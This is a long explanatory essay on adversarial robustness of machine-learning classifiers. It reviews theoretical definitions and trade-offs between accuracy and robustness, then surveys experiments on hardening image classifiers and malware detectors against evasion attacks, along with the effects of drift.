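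They also ran an experiment with 100 features and 7,232 random training examples. A standard learning algorithm started with a rule that required all 100 features to be on, then removed any feature that was off in a "yes" example. If the true rule has 20 features, only about one random input in a million satisfies it, so the training data almost never contain a "yes" and the algorithm removes nothing. The resulting rule classifies practically every input as "no" and is right more than 99.99% of the time.

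An attacker has to switch on about 50 features to change this rule's answer. But switching on about 10 is enough to produce an input that deserves a "yes" and gets a "no". The rule looks five times as robust under prediction change or corrupted instance as it does under error region. (With a second algorithm, which learned short rules, the definitions gave similar figures.)

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default. They use it to prove a limit on the robustness of every classifier when inputs are spread evenly over all combinations of n on/off features. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, an attacker who can flip about 1.17√n features can raise its error rate to 50%, and about 2.34√n flips raise it to 99%. With 10,000 features, those are about 117 and 234 flips. This happens because, in a space with so many dimensions, almost every point is close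 to any region of moderate size, including the region where the classifier errs. They point out that real pictures and sounds are not spread evenly, so the figures don't apply to them.

### The price in training data

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, asked how many examples a learner needs to become robust in the error-region sense, which they call "exact in the ball". They call the corrupted-instance definition "constant in the ball" and reject it for their purposes, partly because of parity rules, where the answer depends on whether an even or odd number of chosen features are on. Flipping one of those features always changes the correct answer, so even a perfect classifier would have a robust accuracy of zero under this definition.

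Under a standard theory of machine learning, a learner with enough examples will do well whatever distribution the data come from. Gourdeau and colleagues' main result is a proof that no such guarantee is possible for robust learning, except in trivial cases, even if the attacker can flip only one feature.

For example, suppose the true rule is either "feature 1 is on" or "feature 2 is on", and in all natural data the two features are on or off together. Both rules fit all natural data, so a learner can pick either without making an error on it. An attacker who flips one of the two features creates an input that the two rules label differently. The learner has no evidence about which rule is right, and more natural data would not provide any. For at least one of the two possible true rules, the attacker will therefore succeed on at least half the inputs.

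Learning becomes possible if nearby inputs have similar probabilities and the attacker's budget, the number of features it can flip, is small. For monotone conjunctions, a manageable number of examples is enough if the budget is proportional to log n, but not if it grows faster. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022), by the same group, shows that the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the budget. If that number doubles with every extra feature, a budget of 10 requires about a thousand times as many examples, and a budget of 20 about a million times as many.

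*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) extends the bound to linear classifiers, the type used in early spam filters, because they include conjunctions as a special case. The growth remains exponential even if the learner, in addition to receiving random examples, can ask for the true labels of inputs close to its training data. An oracle that checks the whole neighbourhood of an example and returns any input on which the model is wrong can help. If the oracle searches a smaller region than the attacker does, robust learning is again impossible for many kinds of rule unless the learner can assume something about the data.

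These are worst-case results about simple rules, and real data may be easier to learn from. But they suggest a difficulty for models that are soon replaced. A spam filter that learns from one week's mail has a limited supply of examples, and making it robust can greatly increase the number it needs.

### A proof that accuracy and robustness can conflict

The usual theoretical reference for the accuracy trade-off is *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018). They use the standard definition and an artificial data set, in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has two kinds of feature:

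- One strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- A large number d of weak features. Each comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on ηy, where η is a small number.

If p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, one weak feature predicts the label barely better than a coin toss. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01 and a mean three standard deviations from zero, so its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time. A classifier that averages the weak features and ignores the strong one is therefore more accurate than the strong feature alone, which matches the label 95% of the time.

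An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, or 0.06, can shift every weak feature by that amount towards the wrong class, which moves its centre from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then have the distribution they would have under the opposite label, and the averaging classifier is right less than 1% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign.

A cleverer classifier might combine the two kinds of evidence. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier whose clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

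δp / (1 − p).

With δ = 0.01 and p = 0.95, the ceiling is 0.01 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 19%. The strong feature is misleading on 5% of unaltered inputs. A classifier that errs on only 1% of all inputs can be wrong on at most a fifth of those, so when the strong and weak features conflict, its prediction must match the weak ones at least 80% of the time.

Under attack, the weak features always indicate the wrong class. The strong feature is still right on 95% of inputs, but these look just like the unaltered inputs on which the strong feature is wrong. The classifier therefore still follows the weak features at least 80% of the time, which is now a mistake, so it is right on at most 20% of the 95%, or 19% of all inputs. On the remaining 5%, both kinds of feature are wrong. The classifier could get these right only by also making mistakes on easy, unaltered inputs, which would use up its 1% error allowance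 for very little gain.

The ceiling on robust accuracy falls quickly as clean accuracy rises, from 76% at a clean accuracy of 96% to only 0.19% at the 99.99% that the commenter wants from a malware detector. The malware figure is only an illustration, because there is no reason to think malware data have a strong feature with p = 0.95. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% with or without an attack. Collecting more data would not remove the conflict, because it comes from the distribution of the data.

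The definition matters here too, because after the attack the weak features are statistically identical to those of the opposite class. Someone who knew only the probabilities would say that the label had probably changed, and under an error-region definition based on those probabilities, the averaging classifier would usually be right. Diochnos and colleagues therefore describe the theorem as a result about corrupted instances. It applies when an attack changes the features but not the true label, as when a spammer adds friendly words to a sales message.

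### The assumption about separation

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real image data are not like this. They call data r-separated if any two inputs with different labels are at least 2r apart, and they construct a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class. Suppose an attacker moves an input x by less than r. The altered input is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, because x started at least 2r away from them. The classifier therefore labels every input correctly, even after any alteration smaller than r, so accuracy and robustness do not conflict on r-separated data.

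Yang and colleagues examined four commonly used image datasets, with pixel values from 0 to 1. For each training image, they found the closest image with a different label.

| Image set | Usual ℓ∞ budget | Smallest distance between training images with different labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
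| Restricted ImageNet (animals) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

In every set the distance is more than twice the usual budget. The last two figures hold only after discarding a handful of images, some very noisy and some duplicates with conflicting labels. Distances from test images to training images were slightly larger.

The disagreement therefore depends only on whether inputs with different true labels can lie within twice the attacker's budget of each other. They can in the data Tsipras and colleagues use. Bell curves extend indefinitely and the strong feature is sometimes wrong, so the same input could come from either class. When a harmless file and a malicious one are that close, the attacker can turn both into the same third file. A classifier can give that file only one label, so it cannot be robust at both originals.

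Yang and colleagues prove that a good classifier exists, but they don't show how to train one. Their construction requires knowing exactly which inputs belong to each class, and Gourdeau's results show how hard this can be to learn from examples. The networks that Yang and colleagues hardened did lose accuracy. The researchers attribute this to current training methods, because the hardened networks did much better on their training images than on new ones. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to prevent memorisation, narrowed the gap.

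Their measurements also cover only images. A photograph of a dog rarely differs from a photograph of a cat by a few faint pixels, but a clean installer and the same installer with a little malicious code added could have nearly identical features. Mangal and colleagues, who base their objection to the trade-off on this argument, call the assumption mild and realistic. That may well be right for animals and house numbers, but for malware someone would have to measure it, using the features and the budget that a particular detector faces.

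### Models that ignore too much

In case C in the table of definitions, an input's true label changes but the classifier's answer does not. Such an input is called an invariance-based adversarial example. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) created such examples deliberately in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They altered handwritten digits within a perturbation budget until people read them as different digits, then tested whether hardened models changed their answers too.

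Their automated attack takes a digit, finds the most similar image of another digit after small shifts and rotations, and moves the pixels towards it. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with ordinary ones. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, the automated attack changed how people read 37 out of 100 digits, and the handmade edits did so 88% of the time.

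Tramèr and colleagues also tested a model with a proven guarantee: on 87% of test digits, no change within a budget of 0.4 could move it from the correct label. Its labels matched people's on only 63% of the 100 automated examples and 12% of the handmade ones. Tramèr and colleagues don't dispute the proof. The labels differed because the model kept the original one even when the picture had turned into something else.

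On the automated examples that had changed people's minds at that budget, an undefended network's labels matched people's 51% of the time, compared with 8% for one hardened model. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with increasing budgets, and those trained with larger budgets missed real changes more often. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, but networks hardened against large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

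These results also expose a gap in the separation argument. Images of different digits in MNIST are at least 0.737 apart, so by that argument a classifier could be perfectly robust to changes of up to about 0.37. Yet with a budget of 0.3, the automated attack changed how people read 21 out of 100 digits. MNIST is well separated because it contains tidy, centred digits and very few ambiguous ones. Across all the images that people can recognise as digits, different digits are much closer together. A network can learn to ignore meaningful changes and still score well on the test set, because the test set contains no images that would reveal this error.

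A smaller budget doesn't fully solve the problem, because some inputs need a larger change than others before their true label changes. A budget small enough for one digit may fail to cover changes to another that nobody would notice. A better distance is also hard to find. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one that always places inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels is as hard as classification itself. Anyone who had such a distance could classify each new input by giving it the label of its nearest known example.

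This suggests another way hardening could shorten time-to-bypass. An attacker could start with a harmless program that a hardened detector accepts and make it malicious with one small change, such as pointing its updater at a different server. A detector that has learned to ignore small changes to harmless programs might ignore this one too. The evidence comes from handwritten digits, so this is only a plausible mechanism for malware.

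A vendor could respond by hardening the detector only around malicious files. The detector would then have to flag everything within the budget of a known malicious file, including any harmless programs. It would miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, which the commenter considers ruinous.

### Tolerating a few failures

Some researchers keep the budget but relax the demand that the model be right on every input within it. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, require it to be right on most of them. Let δ now stand for a random change within the budget, and choose a tolerance ρ, such as 1%. The model is probabilistically robust at x if

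P( f(x + δ) ≠ y ) ≤ ρ.

Under this definition, no more than a share ρ of random changes may fool the model. With ρ = 0 this is almost the standard definition, because the model can fail only on changes that have zero probability of occurring at random. Other compromises average the model's loss over random changes, or give extra weight to the worst changes. Robey and colleagues object that the settings of those methods have no clear meaning, whereas a ρ of 1% is easy to explain.

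The relaxation removes much of the theoretical disadvantage of robustness. For two classes whose data follow bell curves, Robey and colleagues prove that the accuracy gap between the best probabilistically robust classifier and the best ordinary one shrinks towards zero as the number of features grows, for any ρ above zero, but remains at ρ = 0. They also describe learning problems in which probabilistic robustness needs no more examples than ordinary learning, while full robustness needs many more. Robey repeats both claims in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025).

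The accuracy trade-off disappears because random changes in high dimensions are nearly harmless. Suppose the spam filter from the first section, which has a thousand features of weight 1, gives a message a score of 1. If every feature shifts at random by up to 0.01, most of the shifts cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.18. Fewer than one random change in ten million would get the message through. The filter therefore easily passes the probabilistic test, but a spammer who pushes every feature in the same direction can defeat it with a shift of only about 0.001 in each.

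Robey and colleagues found this pattern on CIFAR-10. They tested each network with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, both against random changes and against a standard attack that searches for the most damaging change.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Share of images robust to at least 99% of random changes | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial training | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
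| Probabilistically robust training | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

Training for probabilistic robustness keeps nearly all the clean accuracy and copes best with random changes, but against a real attacker it is no better than having no defense. Lowering ρ adds some resistance to attack but reduces clean accuracy. Probabilistic robustness is therefore a sensible aim for a camera with a dirty lens or a noisy sensor, and it is closer to NIST's idea of steady performance in varied circumstances than to security. Spammers and malware writers choose their changes deliberately, so definitions that account for the attacker's effort suit those cases better.

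### From theorems to deployed systems

Before spending anything on hardening a malware detector, a company could search its own data for the closest pairs of harmless and malicious files, as Yang and colleagues did for images. If the changes available to an attacker could turn both files in a pair into the same file, no training method will make a detector robust at both. Finding no such pair is less conclusive, because next month's malware may be closer to harmless software than last month's was. The MNIST results also show that a data set can look well separated when the wider population of inputs is not.

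The choice of model depends heavily on how often the company will be attacked, which no theorem can determine. In the example from Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier that averages the weak features is nearly 100% accurate on unaltered inputs and nearly 0% accurate on attacked ones, while one that uses the strong feature is 95% accurate on both. If attackers alter a share q of all inputs, the averaging classifier's overall accuracy is roughly 1 − q, so it is the better choice as long as q is below about 5%.

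Yang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to self-driving cars, which mostly encounter ordinary street signs. If the trade-off were unavoidable, they write, robust machine learning would be "unlikely to be very useful". These researchers want robust models, yet their point is close to the commenter's complaint. But simply counting errors gives them all equal weight. One piece of ransomware that gets through can do more harm than a thousand false alarms, and a company with determined enemies might accept the 95% model at a much lower q.

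The budget is also an assumption. Theorists can choose a different A(x), but only observing attackers can show whether that choice is right.

All these definitions also leave out time, and none of the theorems about robust accuracy gives how long a detector would take to bypass. Diochnos and colleagues note that the definitions depend only on whether a harmful x′ exists, and that finding it might be computationally infeasible. A detector with low robust accuracy could therefore last months longer than one with a higher score if its weak points are harder to find.

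## Controlled experiments on images and malware

The theorems do not establish how much accuracy a real model loses through hardening. For photographs, researchers have measured the loss many times, and it has shrunk considerably since 2017. For malware, the results range from no loss to the near-collapse of the detector, depending on how it was trained. The experiments are less useful for judging the commenter's claim about time-to-bypass, because they count successful attacks and do not measure how long attackers take.

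### How adversarial training works

The standard recipe comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They look for the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that minimise the worst-case loss given in the first section. This is a min-max problem, because the defender minimises a loss that the attacker maximises. Nobody can solve either half exactly for a large neural network, so training alternates between rough solutions:

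1. Take a batch of training pictures and move each to a random point within the budget.
2. Work out, for every pixel, whether making it lighter or darker increases the loss, and shift it a small step that way.
3. If a pixel is now further than ε from its original value, pull it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
5. Adjust the weights so that the model does better on the altered pictures, keeping the original labels.

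Steps 2 to 4 are called projected gradient descent, or PGD, and can also be used to attack trained models. Each repetition requires a full pass forward and back through the network, so training this way takes much more computation than ordinary training. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, estimate that it takes eight to ten times as much on average.

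The method only works if PGD finds something close to the worst allowed picture. To check this, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The losses it reached were similar, with no outliers, so a much worse picture, if one exists, would be hard to find this way. When large changes to the pictures were allowed, networks trained only against the single-step fast gradient sign method learned to recognise the few patterns it produces and had no resistance to PGD. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks gave the same answer for every picture.

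### The loss on photographs

Mądry and colleagues trained a large network on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. With ordinary training it had a clean accuracy of 95.2%. They then hardened it against changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 in every pixel, and its clean accuracy was 87.3%. Errors on unaltered pictures had therefore risen from 4.8% to 12.7%. In return, the network got 45.8% of pictures right under the strongest attack they tried. On handwritten digits, hardening cost almost nothing: clean accuracy was 98.8%, against 99.2% with ordinary training, and accuracy under attack was 89.3%. (The budget there was 0.3, which Tramèr and colleagues later found was enough to turn some digits into others.)

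This was one of the two papers the commenter cited for the loss of accuracy, and it supports the claim. The other, *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022), adds a cleaning step to randomised smoothing, which takes the most common answer over many noisy copies of an input. A diffusion model (the kind that generates pictures by starting from noise) removes the noise from each copy before the classifier processes it. If one answer wins by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no change to the input within a certain ℓ2 distance can alter that answer.

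"Free" in the title means that the system needed no new training, since the diffusion model and the classifier already existed. Accuracy still fell. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the classifier alone was right 88.6% of the time. Inside the system, it was right on 82.8% of unaltered pictures and had a guarantee against changes of up to 0.5 on 71.1%. For a budget of 3, it was right on 60.0% of unaltered pictures and had a guarantee on 13.1%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 97.9% to 88.1%, or to 91.2% after some extra training.

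The paper is also evidence that robustness was coming with a smaller loss of accuracy. The best earlier systems guaranteed 57% of ImageNet pictures at a budget of 0.5, with clean accuracies of 66% to 68%, although they had less training data. Certification still took a lot of computation. To certify one CIFAR-10 picture, Carlini and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of it. Their system handled 825 copies a second on a high-end graphics chip, so each picture took about two minutes. Classifying a picture without certifying the answer takes far fewer copies, perhaps ten.

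*RobustBench*, a public ranking, has tracked progress since then by testing defended image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks. By 2023 the leading network on its CIFAR-10 list had a clean accuracy of 93.27% and a robust accuracy of 71.07%, with the same budget Mądry and colleagues used. Robust accuracy had risen by 25 points in six years. Clean accuracy was only two points below that of Mądry and colleagues' ordinary network, but ordinary networks had improved too, and it was nearly five points below that of the 97.9% classifier.

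This took a lot of computing power. Its developers trained a much larger network on 50 million synthetic pictures, a thousand times the number of real pictures in the CIFAR-10 training set. Accuracy is also lower on harder tasks. The top network on RobustBench's list for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred kinds of object instead of ten, has a clean accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of 42.66%. Even these robust accuracies are upper bounds. The second-place network scored 44.78% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a more specialised attack reduced its score to 42.25%.

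The commenter was therefore right about image classifiers in 2022. The loss is now much smaller on easy photographs for anyone who can afford the training. Whether a loss of two to five points is acceptable depends on the application.

### Why small losses matter for malware

A malware detector that lost two points of accuracy would fail the standard in *The AI RMF Does not Address Common Needs*, which asks for "99.99% accuracy" on the grounds that analysts cannot cope with the false positives below that level. Accuracy is a poor measure of the false-positive problem because it depends on what share of the files are malicious. If a company scans a million files a day and 100 are malicious, a detector that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate. A detector that flags 0.01% of harmless files and misses 4% of malware would score only 98% on a test with equal numbers of each, yet it might be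 a very good product.

The false positive rate determines how much time analysts spend on false alarms. On a million harmless files a day, a rate of 0.01% gives 100 false alarms and a rate of 0.1% gives 1,000. At ten minutes per alarm, two analysts could just about clear the 100, but the 1,000 would take about twenty-one analysts. If the same day's traffic also contains 1,000 malicious files and the detector catches 960 of them, 91% of alarms are real at the lower rate, but only 49% are at the higher rate.

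For this reason, malware researchers usually fix the false positive rate and report the detection rate, the share of malicious files that the detector flags. If hardening makes a detector worse at telling malicious files from harmless ones, the detector then misses more malware. The fixed rate is usually 0.1%, ten times what the commenter would tolerate. Stricter tests need more data than researchers tend to have. The largest test set in the malware experiments below has 13,926 harmless files, so a false positive rate of 0.1% is about fourteen files and 0.01% is one or two. That is too few to measure a change in the rate reliably, so these experiments cannot show what hardening does at the commenter's threshold.

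### Features and working programs

Malware is also often harder than a photograph to rebuild from its features. A picture's features are its pixels, so an attacker who has calculated the right pixels already has the picture. Many malware detectors instead reduce a program to thousands of measurements, such as which system functions it uses, and there is no general way to turn those measurements back into a program.

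Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, gave a formal account of the difference. Let z be a program, φ(z) its list of features, and T a series of edits to the program. An attacker working in feature space may choose any list of numbers close to φ(z) that the model f accepts. An attacker working in problem space has to find edits for which

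f(φ(T(z))) = harmless,

and the edited program T(z) must still do its damage. As Dyrmishi and colleagues summarise the conditions, the attacker must be able to make the edits, the result must look plausible to a human analyst, and the edits must survive any cleaning of the file before the detector reads it.

Changing one feature of a file can also change others. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, note that adding a harmless object to a malicious PDF makes the file larger, so no attacker can add the object and shrink the file with the same edit, though an attack in feature space might do both. They also point out that distance in feature space is a poor guide to whether malware still works. An attacker can pad a program with thousands of instructions that do nothing, which moves its features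 a long way but leaves the malware intact, while removing one JavaScript tag is a tiny change that may disable it.

Training on real attacks is slow. Dyrmishi and colleagues timed AIMED, a problem-space attack on Windows malware that edits a file, runs it in an isolated computer to check that it still works, and breeds new versions from the most promising ones. AIMED took 45 seconds per file, while PGD took 0.002 seconds to produce an altered list of features, about 22,650 times faster. Developers who want thousands of examples have a strong incentive to train on the fast attack and hope that the detector will also resist the slow one.

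### Training on attacks that nobody could carry out

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether that hope is justified in three settings. In each, they hardened one model with an unrealistic attack and another with a realistic one, then tested both with the realistic attack. The figures are the share of attacked inputs that each model still got right.

| Task | Ordinary model | Trained on the unrealistic attack | Trained on the realistic attack |
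|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic from Neris, a botnet | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

For botnet traffic, which comes from networks of hijacked computers, training on the fast attack worked as well as training on the realistic one. None of the fast attack's inputs could have been real traffic, because they broke simple rules such as total bytes equaling connections times bytes per connection. But both attacks mostly exploited the same weakness, a feature counting the bytes sent from one port, so training on either attack fixed it.

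For tweets, the unrealistic attack changed single letters, turning "poorly" into "pKorly", and the realistic one swapped words for synonyms. Hardening a model against the misspellings made it slightly more resistant to the synonym swaps. A spelling checker undid 87% of the successful letter changes, so a company could have got much of the protection against misspellings without hardening the model.

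For Windows malware, training on the unrealistic attack did not help. Quadrupling the number of training examples, from 1,500 to 6,000, made no difference. A version of the attack that respected some of the rules of the file format did not help either. A detector trained on it classified 75.8% of attacked files correctly, slightly fewer than the ordinary detector. The explanation is that the attacks make very different changes, including in size, which is what a perturbation budget limits. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured how far each attack moved a file, using as their unit the distance from the original to the nearest harmless file that the detector classified correctly. PGD moved files by an average of 0.02 units, while AIMED moved them by an average of 42 and in a different direction. Training a detector to resist small changes therefore does very little to prepare it for an attacker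 who makes large ones. *AI/ML Security Is Broken Without Realistic Adversarial Testing*, a blog post that draws on the group's research, similarly argues that real attackers want malware that runs and do not care how elegant the change is.

Accuracy held up better than the commenter's claim would suggest. The malware detector trained on AIMED was slightly more accurate on unaltered files than the ordinary one, at 91.2% against 90.6%. The model for tweets lost about three points with realistic training and four with unrealistic training. On traffic from another botnet, Virut, realistic training lowered the chance that the detector ranks a random malicious sample above a random harmless one from 80% to 72%, while unrealistic training lowered it by about one point.

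### Features that attackers cannot change

Tong and colleagues found a way to make feature-space training more useful. Their experiments used four detectors of malicious PDFs and an attack called EvadeML, which inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a file, then checks on an isolated computer that the file is still harmful. The table gives the share of 100 malicious test files for which EvadeML failed to find a version that evaded the detector.

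| Detector | Ordinary | Trained on altered features | The same, with conserved features fixed | Trained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (file structure) | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost (file structure) | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate (content, numerical features) | 2% | 100% | – | 96% |
| PDFRate (content, on/off features) | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |

A feature is conserved if changing it alone would break the malware. A PDF that runs a malicious script when opened, for example, needs an entry that tells the PDF reader to run it. Tong and colleagues identified 8 conserved features among the 6,087 that SL2013 uses. They then repeated the feature-space training but did not let the simulated attacker change those 8. This kept impossible attacks out of the training, and the detector's resistance to EvadeML rose from 62% to 87%.

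A detector that used only the 8 conserved features stopped EvadeML every time but was otherwise inaccurate. When Tong and colleagues set it to flag 4% of harmless files, or 40,000 in every million, it still missed 11% of ordinary malware. As the commenter argued, a model can be perfectly robust to an attack and still be useless to analysts.

The detectors that kept all their features did much better. By the ranking measure used for Virut, SL2013 stayed above 99.9% after training on EvadeML and after training with conserved features fixed. Plain feature-space training left the scores of all four detectors at about 99% or higher, but detection got worse at low false positive rates, where a security company would run them. An average score can hide this loss, which is the damage the commenter cares about most. The loss was clear for Hidost at false positive rates below 1%. Fixing the conserved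 features recovered much of the lost detection, though SL2013 still did slightly worse at the very lowest rates.

The last row of the table shows that changing a model's features can stop an attack without hardening. PDFRate had almost no defence against EvadeML when it used exact counts and sizes, but EvadeML never succeeded when Tong and colleagues recorded only whether each item was present or absent. This result supports the commenter's view that the choice of features matters. The blog version of the comment gives the example of Facebook's 2018 spam model, which ignored the content of messages, which spammers can easily rewrite, and relied on how users behaved.

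However, a detector that resists one attack may fail against another. Tong and colleagues tried five other attacks, including MalGAN, which uses a neural network to decide what to add to a file. Most detectors that had resisted EvadeML, whether through training or through their features, let through every file that MalGAN altered. Those trained with conserved features held fixed stopped all of them. In another test, the researchers rewrote key words in the PDF as character codes, which hid them from PDFRate. The version trained on EvadeML caught only 30% of the files, while the version trained on altered features caught all of them.

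Tong's results seem to conflict with Dyrmishi's, since feature-space training gave broad protection in Tong's experiments and none in Dyrmishi's. The detectors and file types were different, but the size of the changes may matter more. Tong's simulated attacker tried to look as harmless as possible, with only a small penalty for larger changes, whereas Dyrmishi's made only very small changes. If this explains the difference, the standard definition could still be useful for malware, but only with a set A(x) that resembles what attackers do, which a set defined by a small ℓp budget does not.

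### Training on working malware

Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, ran the largest of these malware experiments. Their detector, MalConv, is a neural network that reads the bytes of a Windows program directly. They attacked it in three ways, all of which are meant to leave the program working:

- swapping instructions for equivalent ones;
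- moving blocks of code elsewhere in the file and filling the gaps with instructions that do nothing;
- adding bytes at the end of the file that the computer never runs.

The attacker knew everything about the detector and had up to 200 rounds to alter each of 100 malicious files. An attack succeeded if the file's score fell below the threshold at which the detector flags 0.1% of harmless files. Against the ordinary detector, moving code succeeded 90% of the time, adding bytes 84% and swapping instructions 26%.

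Lucas and colleagues then trained the detector on batches in which half the files had been modified by an attack. They estimated that producing enough of these files with the existing instruction-swapping method would take a single process 31 years. To shorten this, they limited each attack to ten rounds, rewrote slow code, and spread the work over 13 servers, which reduced a full pass through the training data to between one and ten days. Training on random edits, which need no knowledge of the model, reduced the success of the code-moving attack only from 90% to 78%, while training on edits aimed at fooling the model reduced it to 13%.

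A year later, many of the same researchers published a faster method, GreedyBlock, in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024). It overwrites the blocks of bytes that most influence the detector's output, whether or not the program still runs afterward. The table compares the most robust detector from each kind of training. The second column gives the success rate of the most successful attack on that detector, and the last gives total computing time, which the researchers could divide among many machines.

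| Training | Best attack's success | Detection at 0.1% false positives | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 96% | – |
| On swapped instructions | 94% | 96% | 341 days |
| On moved code | 71% | 93% | 117 days |
| On added bytes | 80% | 87% | 6 days |
| On all three | 33% | 91% | 173 days |
| GreedyBlock | 17% | 96% | 11 days |

Training on a single attack left the detector vulnerable to the others, much as Tong and colleagues found with PDFs. Training on all three protected it more broadly, including against some attacks it had not seen. Against other edits, such as renaming sections of the file, it classified 49% of attacked files correctly, compared with 23% for the ordinary detector. But it missed 9% of unaltered malware, more than twice as much as the ordinary detector did.

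Whether hardening a detector is worthwhile depends on how common the attacks are, as in the artificial example from Tsipras and colleagues. In the 2023 paper, a detector trained on moved code missed 5.4% of ordinary malware and 9% of files with moved code, while the original detector missed 3.9% and 90%. If a share q of all malware has moved code, the hardened detector misses less in total when q is above about 1.8%. For the detector trained on all three attacks, the break-even share of moved code is about 6%. These figures are rough because the attacks were tested on files that the original detector had caught with high confidence, and the attacker had full access to the model.

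GreedyBlock is the best evidence against the claim that hardening must hurt a malware detector, since detection stayed at 96%. It also seems to contradict Dyrmishi's finding that unrealistic examples are useless for malware. It probably works because its changes resemble those in real attacks. Moving code and adding bytes both leave long runs of bytes that the attacker has chosen to mislead the detector, and GreedyBlock writes such runs. The researchers trained 375 versions, and the table shows the most robust, which they chose and scored using the same 100 files and the same attacks. That version would probably do somewhat worse on new files.

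### Hardening that made evasion easier

Lucas and colleagues (2023) found some laboratory support for the commenter's claim that hardening can shorten time-to-bypass. When they trained the detector on files with up to 5% extra bytes instead of 1%, its detection rate at a 0.1% false positive rate fell from 96% to 17%. Attacks that added bytes then succeeded more often than they had against the ordinary detector. The same thing happened with larger budgets in an early version of GreedyBlock.

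This happens because the company has to keep false alarms down. Suppose a detector scores each file from 0 to 100, and almost no harmless file scores above 40. The company can flag everything above 40, so malware that scores 90 has to lose 50 points to evade detection. If hardening causes many harmless files to score 80, the company has to raise its threshold to perhaps 85, and the same malware has to lose only 5 points. The hardened detector may therefore be easier to evade even if each edit moves the score less.

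So hardening can make a malware detector easier to bypass, but no company would knowingly release a detector that misses 83% of malware. It would be more worrying if hardening had this effect on detectors that still caught most malware, but the evidence mostly suggests it doesn't. In the 2023 experiments, the detectors that kept their detection rates above 90% were harder to attack, and attacks needed more rounds to succeed as training went on. One defence, which hid a random quarter of a program's executable bytes from the detector, reduced the success of the code-moving attack from 86% to 65% but also cut detection from 96% to 56%.

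The number of rounds is still a poor measure of time-to-bypass. Adding bytes takes about five seconds per file, and the best version of this attack succeeded 17% of the time against the GreedyBlock detector. An attacker who tried one malicious file after another would need about six on average, or half a minute. Against the ordinary detector, the first file would usually get through. Hardening therefore makes the attack take about six times as long, but half a minute is no protection. Real attackers rarely have a copy of the model, so they spend most of their time finding out what it will accept, and the experiments don't measure that time.

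### Drift

A detector gets worse over time even if nobody attacks it. According to the commenter, a malware model's false alarms stay rare throughout its life because harmless software changes slowly, but missed malware rises sharply a few months after release. The commenter takes this as a sign that attackers have found a bypass and that it has spread. The rise could also come from drift, if new kinds of malware have appeared whose authors weren't trying to evade this detector.

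Hardening could shorten a model's useful life by delaying its release. Lucas, Lin and colleagues note that faster training helps keep a detector accurate on the latest programs. If a company replaces its model every month and hardening adds ten days, each model's training data is ten days older at release. Testing also causes delays. The researchers estimate that attacking one finished detector takes between half a day and 35 days of computing time.

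An ordinary test set mixes old and new files, so it cannot show any of this. TESSERACT, a method that Pendlebury and colleagues published in 2019, requires every training file to be older than every test file and tracks a detector's performance month by month. A company could use it to compare how quickly a hardened detector and an ordinary one get worse. Some newer benchmarks test drift and evasion separately. The ELSA competition for Android malware detectors has one track for drift and others for deliberate attacks. EMBER2024, a public dataset, has a separate set of malicious files that antivirus products at first failed to detect.

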